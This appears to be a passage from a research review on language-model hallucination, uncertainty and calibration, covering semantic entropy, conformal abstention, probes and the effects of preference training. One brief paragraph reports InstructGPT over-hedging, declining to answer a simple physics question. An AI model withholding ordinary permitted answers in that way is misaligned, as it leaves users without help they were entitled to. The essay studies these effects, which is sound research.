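Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. The list includes each model at every stage of its training, so more training data does not help. A stronger version of the argument chooses the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 3, for example, is then wrong on question 3 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its work.

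The proof is valid, but it shows only that for any set of models there is some possible truth that they get wrong. It constructs that truth from the models' own answers, and nothing suggests that the real world is arranged in this way. Its definition of hallucination is also so broad that it applies to a pocket calculator. Xu and colleagues do give some concrete tasks that existing models can't do, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so as n grows, listing them soon takes more time than any current model can use. This limit is real, but it has little to do with models inventing facts such as people's birthdays.

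Abstention complicates this argument too. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever the truth is something else, but Xu and colleagues accept in their discussion that a model can refuse any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They claim only that a model that answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. They also accept that their main theorem does not cover models that draw on outside knowledge. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) is stricter and counts refusal as a failure to complete the task. Its example is a prompt asking a model for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. No system could do this, so failing is not evidence of untruthfulness.

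*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar proof to argue that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This conclusion does not follow, because users can be very unlikely to encounter any of an infinite set of errors. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions.

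Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask, a suitable training method can make the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes, given enough training data with acceptable answers. Their proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions and returns an empty string for anything else. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula gives more than 10³⁰ examples. They also show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about language.

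So their theorem refutes the argument from diagonalisation but does not show that real models will become reliable. The memorising program fails mainly on questions it has never seen, which the Good-Turing estimate measures. The statistical bound is much closer than the diagonalisation argument to the problem developers face.

### Stated confidence as learned text

A model that abstains at the right times may still be unable to report how sure it is. Training on stated percentages rewards the model for writing the right number, whatever the number is based on. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the geography questions in its training set and 30% of the chemistry questions. It would be perfectly calibrated on that set if it wrote "80%" after every geography answer and "30%" after every chemistry answer, without assessing any answer individually. On harder geography questions, "80%" could then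 be far too high.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined how a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token, affect its stated confidence. The activations at the last token before the answer directly determine the answer's first token. Changing them had no causal effect on stated confidence, although it should have if stated confidence were a readout of the answer's token probabilities. The activations that did affect it came after the answer, which suggests that the model assesses an answer separately from producing it.

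*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that models encode calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions in their activations. Shifting the activations along one direction therefore does not shift them along the other.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that activations after the answer predicted whether Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 would later abstain. Altering these activations changed Gemma 4's behavior, so the model uses this signal. But the signal was only loosely related to whether the answer was correct, and a model can be firmly committed to a wrong answer.

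Reading the activations directly may not help much. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The study's confidence measure, derived from the model's output, did about as well, at 0.62. At that point, at least, the activations held no better information about the model's errors that training could teach it to express.

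These findings support the sceptics' claim that no link is guaranteed, but they don't show that training can't create one. An assessment a model makes after answering can still be accurate.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as programmed guardrails, knowledge bases and human control. Their proof also applies to methods that estimate a model's uncertainty only by sampling and comparing its answers, because a program that does this is itself a computable function. Such methods can therefore reduce errors but can't guarantee that none remain.

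Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that training models to be truthful has only partly worked. They try to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when the model answers the same question again. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

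Their method first samples ten answers to the same question. A second language model then compares the answers and groups those that entail each other. If "It targets KRAS G12C" implies "The target is KRAS G12C" and the reverse also holds, the two count as one meaning. The method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get P(c), the probability of meaning c, and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over all meanings.

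If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace P(c). The table shows the result of this simpler version for ten answers.

| How the ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- |
| All ten agree | 0 |
| Eight and two | 0.50 |
| Five and five | 0.69 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

A system can then abstain or warn the user when the entropy is above a threshold. Grouping answers by meaning matters because ordinary entropy rises when the wording varies, even if the meaning stays the same.

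Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. It had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting errors, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). A classifier trained on the models' activations scored 0.687, and did worse when it was trained on a different set of questions from the one it was tested on. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no training examples. But P(True) worked better on larger models, and the models tested are now old, so semantic entropy's lead may be smaller today.

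Long texts take more work to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims, had a language model write questions that would be answered by each claim, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

The main drawback is the computation required. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, and if all ten differ, grouping them by meaning can take up to 90 entailment checks. The grouping can also go wrong. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

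### A guarantee on the error rate

Semantic entropy gives a score but doesn't determine how high that score should be before a system abstains. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) choose a threshold that limits the error rate. Their system samples several answers, has the model judge which ones match, and scores each answer by its number of matches. It gives the highest-scoring answer, or abstains if that answer's score is below the threshold, λ.

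To set λ, they run the system on n questions with known answers. Let α be the error rate that the user will accept and W(λ) the number of questions that the system answers wrongly at threshold λ. They choose the smallest λ for which

(W(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 test questions and a limit α of 5%, the system may answer at most 49 of them wrongly. This guarantees that the expected share of new questions it answers wrongly is at most α. The guarantee holds for any model and any score if the new question and the test questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

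This guarantee limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers only 10% of questions could therefore get half of those wrong and still meet the limit. A system that always abstains also meets it. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of test questions, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues offer versions that hold with high probability, but these need a wider safety margin. The guarantee no longer applies if users start asking about a subject that the test questions didn't cover.

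In experiments with a Gemini Pro model, the method kept errors within the chosen limits. On a set of questions with long answers, it abstained much less often than methods based on token probability, while on short trivia answers the two performed about equally well. It requires no change to the model, but it needs correct answers to the test questions. Comparing every pair of answers also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. A version that needs less computation compares only one answer with the others.

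### Errors that a model repeats

Both methods use agreement as a sign that an answer is right, so they miss errors that a model makes every time. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text may repeat it in all ten samples, giving a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to catch such errors, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness.

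The problem may get worse as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common. All four types of detection method it tested struggled with consistent errors. Adding information from a second model's activations helped, because different models often repeat different errors, but this requires access to the second model's internals.

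Conformal abstention keeps its guarantee even when errors are consistent, but it may have to refuse every question to do so. Suppose a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample on 6% of the test questions. No threshold can separate these answers from correct ones that are also the same in every sample, so the system can meet a 5% error limit only by refusing everything. Post-training has an advantage over methods that only compare samples, because a reward that checks answers against a reference can penalise a repeated error as heavily as a random one.

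## Whether models hold a usable signal of what they know

Training with a reward based on checking its answers can teach a model to doubt its repeated errors only if the model's computation differs between those errors and its correct answers. Researchers have looked for such a difference by asking models to check their own answers and by examining their activations.

### Asking a model to check its answer

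Much of this work goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, who tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their P(True) prompt asks a model whether a proposed answer is true. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" usually stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination.

Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. If the five answers to a question about the third president of the United States are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, the list shows that the model's answers vary, so this method partly measures agreement among them. This method helped less with code and worked mathematics than with short answers. Across five sets of tasks, the answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were right much more often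 than its answers overall.

Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when judging smaller models' answers than when judging their own. The largest model was also biased against the option "none of the above". A model can choose among listed options just by comparing them, but to reject them all it must judge each one on its own. Good calibration on multiple-choice tests is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems.

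Newer models show the same ability but are poorly calibrated. Xie and colleagues asked five recent open models whether their answers were correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On trivia questions, these probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. However, they bunched near 0 and 1, which gave an ECE of 0.18 to 0.41, so they needed rescaling.

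### Predicting success from the question alone

A model has to be trained to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A question with 20 right answers appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model to predict the label. The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four kinds of question listed.

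| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier, four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model could rank arithmetic questions, but its probabilities were far off, as the Brier scores show. On story completion, it gave low scores to nearly everything. School mathematics is the only task in the table that was in neither training set, and training on the wider set raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75.

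A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for models in general. To check for this, the researchers compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different pre-training text. A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only A answered correctly and 41% on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%. Each model's scores therefore contained some information about that particular model, but the gaps of five and seven points are small, and P(IK) may have mostly measured general difficulty.

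P(IK) responded to information in the prompt, which general difficulty can't explain. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained it only on questions without added context. Hints for mathematics problems also raised it, and even hints that led to a wrong answer raised it somewhat.

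### Features for familiar names

Self-evaluation shows only a model's outputs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined models' internal activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a large number of features, few of them active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

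Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature for unknown names responds to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The researchers also ran the models on the titles of 283 songs released after the training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and those for known names less often.

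These features affect whether the model answers a question. When the researchers boosted the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature made the model invent an answer to a question it normally declined, about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown.

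The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which was trained only to predict text, whereas the chat model was taught to decline questions during fine-tuning. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the chat model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name feature. This suggests that fine-tuning connected refusal to a signal that pre-training had already produced, since a new detector for unfamiliar names should have kept refusals intact. The removal test is better evidence than the boosting, because the boosting used changes about twice the size of the model's normal activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

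The unknown-name feature may originally have controlled the recall of facts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them collect facts about a name and carry them to the end of the prompt. Boosting the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was famous.

The features were more weakly linked to what the model says about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and boosting the features shifted that answer only slightly. They also found a feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model that is active on text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Among questions the model went on to answer, this feature's activation before the answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

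### How recognition switches off a refusal

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism. When it continues plain text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", a guess about an unknown person. As a chat assistant, it replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress that group, and the model answers "Basketball". When researchers boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, such as chess.

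This arrangement fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When asked the same about a less famous researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name weakly activated the recognition features, which held back the refusal, and the model then gave a plausible title. When researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

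Familiarity with a name is thus a poor guide to whether the model has learned a particular fact about the person or thing named. It works for Batkin, about whom the model has learned nothing, and for the sport that made Jordan famous. It is less reliable for people, places and books about which a model has learned some things and not others. Fine-tuning that only strengthens the link between unfamiliar names and refusal would do little for these cases.

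The circuit is only a partial explanation. Researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get clear effects, and boosting the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### Why base models agree with themselves about as often as they are right

Agreement between repeated answers is a different signal, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why it is calibrated in base models. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, counting all wordings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we count only whether the correct reply has that meaning, the average loss is

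−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

The model would lower its loss to 0.673 by reducing the probability of every wording of that answer until the total is 60%. Pre-training should already have made any such improvement that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that no such improvement remains if and only if the model's confidence over meanings is calibrated.

Whether the improvement is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict about itself. The model writes one token at a time, so to make the answer "Paris" less likely however it is worded, it needs to estimate before the first token how likely it is to give that answer. It doesn't need to estimate whether the answer is correct. This step of the argument is partly conjecture, and the researchers tested it in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

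Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. This is consistent with the theory, since a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it in advance. To test the theory more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers the add-ons predicted well were also better calibrated.

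Agreement among samples is therefore a real signal, and it comes from pre-training alone. But calibration is an average, so a well-calibrated model can still repeat a misconception in all 50 samples, provided that such cases are rare among the answers it gives every time.

Measuring agreement on the same samples used to choose the answer can overstate it. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up about 56% of 50 samples on average, just by chance. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) includes a measure that avoids this bias by using 25 samples to choose the answer and the other 25 to measure how often it occurs.

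### Probes for truth

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. The probes worked best on activations at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the answer reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last token of the reply and 0.74 for the better of two versions of P(True). On mathematics, the probe at the answer reached 0.92, while P(True) reached at most 0.60.

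The AUROC was already 0.76 at the end of the trivia question, before the model had given any answer. That is far higher than *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found for Gemma 3 27B, so the strength of the signal varies a lot with the model, the questions and the point at which it is read.

The probes transferred badly. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but this is weak evidence for a general truth signal, because a measure based on token probabilities, which needs no access to activations, did about as well on most of the new datasets. The probes did better mainly when the training and test tasks used similar skills, as with different sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that a model has separate signals for separate skills. If so, a reward based on trivia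 may strengthen the signal for trivia without changing the one for mathematics.

Repeated errors were hard to detect here too. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes on the models' activations to predict the pattern of answers. Across four models, the probes identified questions with more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where at least half the samples gave the same wrong answer, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67.

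Some of these settled mistakes are probably common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". On questions that people usually answer correctly, a signal of familiarity or agreement will look like a signal of truth.

Even so, the probe can sometimes correct repeated errors. When Orgad and colleagues used it to choose among 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. The gains were large where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

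### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and measure the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its activations does better on this measure than any score based on its token probabilities.

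One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Token probability ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three pairs, and P(True) did so in five. A probe did so in all eight, even though the model didn't write "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

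Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best score from token probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was right.

This is knowledge in a limited sense, since the probe identified the answer only after the researchers had supplied it. Reinforcement learning that samples a model's own answers would have nothing to reward in these cases. The probe also often failed to pick the right answer when it was among the samples. At least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44.3% of questions, but the answer the probe ranked highest was right for only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test larger models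 because the method takes so much computation.

### Errors that models detect but let stand

A signal is of little use if the model doesn't act on it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer some 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. These figures imply that about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong, so it was usually right to reject an answer but did so too rarely. It was less biased towards approval when it judged answers it hadn't written, which fits the older finding that a model's own answers are the hardest for it to judge.

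The model's judgment of its answer was largely settled before it was asked for one. A probe reading the activations at the line break right after the answer predicted which wrong answers the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from the model's outputs. Kumaran and colleagues take this to mean that the activations hold more information about accuracy than the stated confidence does. But because the probe predicted the model's judgment rather than whether the answer was correct, the result is not evidence that the activations contained any sign of the errors the model accepted.

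When the model did reject a wrong answer, it changed that answer 97% of the time, and second attempts raised overall accuracy to 79.2%. The probe also weakly predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.614), while the model's outputs did no better than chance.

The gap between judging and acting also appears when models decide whether to abstain. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophy paper whose title refers to acting against one's better judgment, contrasts evidence that internal confidence drives abstention with a finding by Wang and colleagues (2026) that stated confidence does not guide it, even when penalties make abstaining the best choice. A model can therefore state low confidence and answer anyway. Training may improve the stated percentages without changing abstention, or the reverse.

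Post-training can bring a model's stated uncertainty closer to its internal uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* reports that rewarding models for judging their own performance well had this effect. But a model that faithfully reports its internal uncertainty will still be miscalibrated if that internal uncertainty is inaccurate. For example, if Claude 3.5 Haiku had faithfully reported its recognition of Karpathy's name, it would still have been too confident about the paper.

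## What ordinary preference training and reinforcement learning do to confidence

Developers usually train a model to give answers that people like or that a checker accepts, and any change in its confidence is a side effect. This training could distort the confidence signal from pre-training, so that right answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, but the confidence levels no longer match how often the answers are right. Rescaling would repair that. If training instead destroyed the signal, rescaling would not help.

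### Invented answers in InstructGPT and GPT-4

Ouyang and colleagues found that, on tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, their base model. But the version with only supervised fine-tuning made up information even less often.

The supervised version did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The cautious prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

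| Model | True | True and informative | True, cautious prompt | True and informative, cautious prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 44% | 24% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52% | 27% | 85% | 21% |
| With reinforcement learning | 76% | 75% | 94% | 59% |
| With reinforcement learning and pre-training text | 71% | 69% | 61% | 32% |

Under the ordinary prompt, about a quarter of the supervised model's answers were true but uninformative. Reinforcement learning almost eliminated these answers and nearly tripled the share that were both true and informative.

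The model in the third row could still withhold answers when prompted to be cautious. The cautious prompt removed about 19 false answers per 100 questions, along with 16 true and informative ones. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, withholding 35 answers at random would have removed only about 9 false ones, so the model still had a usable signal of which answers were likely to be false. In contrast, the cautious prompt lowered both scores for the model in the last row, which OpenAI released as InstructGPT.

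The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It plots the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in a multiple-choice test against how often those options were right. Before post-training, the points lie close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. Afterwards, they are far from it. Yet the two versions did about equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA. So post-training changed the probabilities the model gave its choices without making those choices less accurate overall. The plots don't show whether right answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones.

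### What a change of temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues had already found in a quick experiment that a preference-trained model was badly miscalibrated. Raising its temperature to 2.5 for every test largely fixed the problem.

Temperature is a number T that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. Applying it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. At T = 2.5, the 97% becomes 68%. If the model had put 99.9% on its first choice and split the rest evenly, the same temperature would give 89%. Both answers looked nearly certain before, but they differed by 2.9 percentage points, and the higher temperature widens that gap to more than 20.

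The mathematics of preference training suggests why one number might be enough. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, β, for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. If the starting model gives answer y the probability p₀(y) and the reward is r(y), the best solution makes the new probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose that judges tend to prefer answers to which the model already assigns high probability, so that r(y) = c ln p₀(y) for some positive constant c. The new probability is then proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + c/β. This is the starting model at a lower temperature, so raising the temperature can undo the change exactly. Real rewards won't follow this formula closely, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

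Later work found that a single temperature often isn't enough. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 8B model after DPO. One temperature lowered its ECE from 0.195 to 0.113, while further fine-tuning aimed at calibration lowered it to 0.024. Low ECE alone doesn't prove that a repair is good, because a model trained only to reduce ECE got close to zero by guessing, with an accuracy of 25%. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token, because preference training shifts calibration unevenly. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more compared with earlier repair methods.

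A pre-trained model can also be used as the reference for recalibrating a post-trained model, without any labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the small model Gemma 3 12B to recalibrate GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

Preference training seems to cause this damage. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, measuring confidence by how much repeated answers agreed. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

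### Asking for a percentage instead

A prompt can recover the signal only if preference training hasn't destroyed it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five preference-trained chatbots, without further training, to state how likely their answers were to be right. Several developers didn't release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the models' probabilities from how often ten sampled answers agreed. The table gives the ECE on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For the last column, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability.

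| Model | Agreement of ten answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Most of the gain on these questions came from making the model consider alternatives, which also reduces overconfidence in people. On TriviaQA, asking for one guess was enough to halve ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.140 to 0.068.

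Discrimination mostly got worse. To measure it, Tian and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence, accepted more and more of them starting from the most confident, and averaged the accuracy along the way. On SciQ, switching from agreement to four guesses raised this score only for ChatGPT, from 0.752 to 0.763. The score fell from 0.820 to 0.815 for GPT-4, from 0.762 to 0.711 for Claude 2, from 0.786 to 0.667 for Claude 1 and from 0.707 to 0.648 for Llama 2. So asking for percentages mostly moved the confidence numbers into a more realistic range, much as rescaling does.

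That is still evidence that preference training had left a signal in these models, but it doesn't show that stated confidence is the better measure in general. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, stated confidence was far higher than token probability and even further above accuracy.

### How judges come to reward assurance

Temperature and percentages involve numbers that users rarely see. In ordinary replies, a model's confidence shows in its wording, which people's preferences directly affect.

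In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Prompts that asked for such expressions raised this to 65%, but the models then used phrases of certainty more often than hedges. Answers with phrases of certainty were right more often than hedged answers (53% against 32%, where guessing would score 25%), but they were still wrong almost half the time.

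The researchers then tested how people interpret these phrases. Participants in a trivia game saw the opening words of an AI's answer about a country's capital and decided whether to rely on it or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that opened with certainty and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain statements such as "The answer is (A)", so a model that stops hedging sounds confident even when it doesn't say it is certain.

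Zhou and colleagues investigated where the confident wording came from by examining base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and the human judgments used in preference training. They identified preference training as a key cause and found that the people who compared answers were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

Even a mild bias against hedging can make a model hedge far less often. Suppose judges see pairs of answers that differ only in that one hedges, and they choose the unhedged answer 60% of the time. A standard reward model fitted to these choices would score the unhedged answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. By the formula above with β = 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of an unhedged answer by exp(ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1), or about 58. A model that used to hedge half the time would now hedge less than 2% of the time. A higher temperature would bring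 some hedges back, but not necessarily on the answers that need them.

Preference training can also make a model too cautious. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why the model sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Judges can easily make a model more or less cautious in general, but to teach it when to be cautious, they would have to know which answers are right, or at least which ones the model is likely to get wrong.

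One way to correct the problem is to calibrate the rewards themselves, which Leng and others explored in 2024, according to Xie and colleagues.

### Why a reward for correctness sharpens probabilities

Correctness-only reinforcement learning replaces the judges and their tastes with a program that checks the final answer. Xie and colleagues argue that it still produces overconfidence, but for a different reason.

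Suppose that on a certain kind of question answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and the model cannot tell the two cases apart. Let p be the probability it gives to A. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers uses the same loss as pre-training, so it teaches the model to match these frequencies and set p at 0.7. Under correctness-only reinforcement learning, the average reward is

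0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest at p = 1. The model earns most by always answering A, and an advantage of 51% to 49% would lead to the same result. In practice training stops before every probability reaches 0 or 1, but each update pushes in that direction.

Xie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 4B, an open model that had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained three copies on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks, one each with supervised fine-tuning, correctness-only reinforcement learning and DPO. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option. For mathematics and trivia, they used the model's "Yes" or "No" verdict on its own answer. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

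| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Reinforcement learning left average AUROC unchanged and slightly lowered ECE, because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near its ceiling. On trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869. Only DPO lowered average AUROC, and its rejected answers for mathematics and trivia were empty strings, so on those tasks it never compared a right answer with a wrong one. The abstract's statement that both methods "degraded confidence reliability" is therefore not quite accurate. The gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on identical data is better evidence for the theory.

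The pattern of confidence also fits the theory. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence was close to 0% for the least confident four-tenths of its trivia answers, although 14% to 30% of these were right, and close to 100% for the most confident four-tenths. After supervised fine-tuning, its confidence rose gradually from 12% in the lowest tenth to 94% in the highest.

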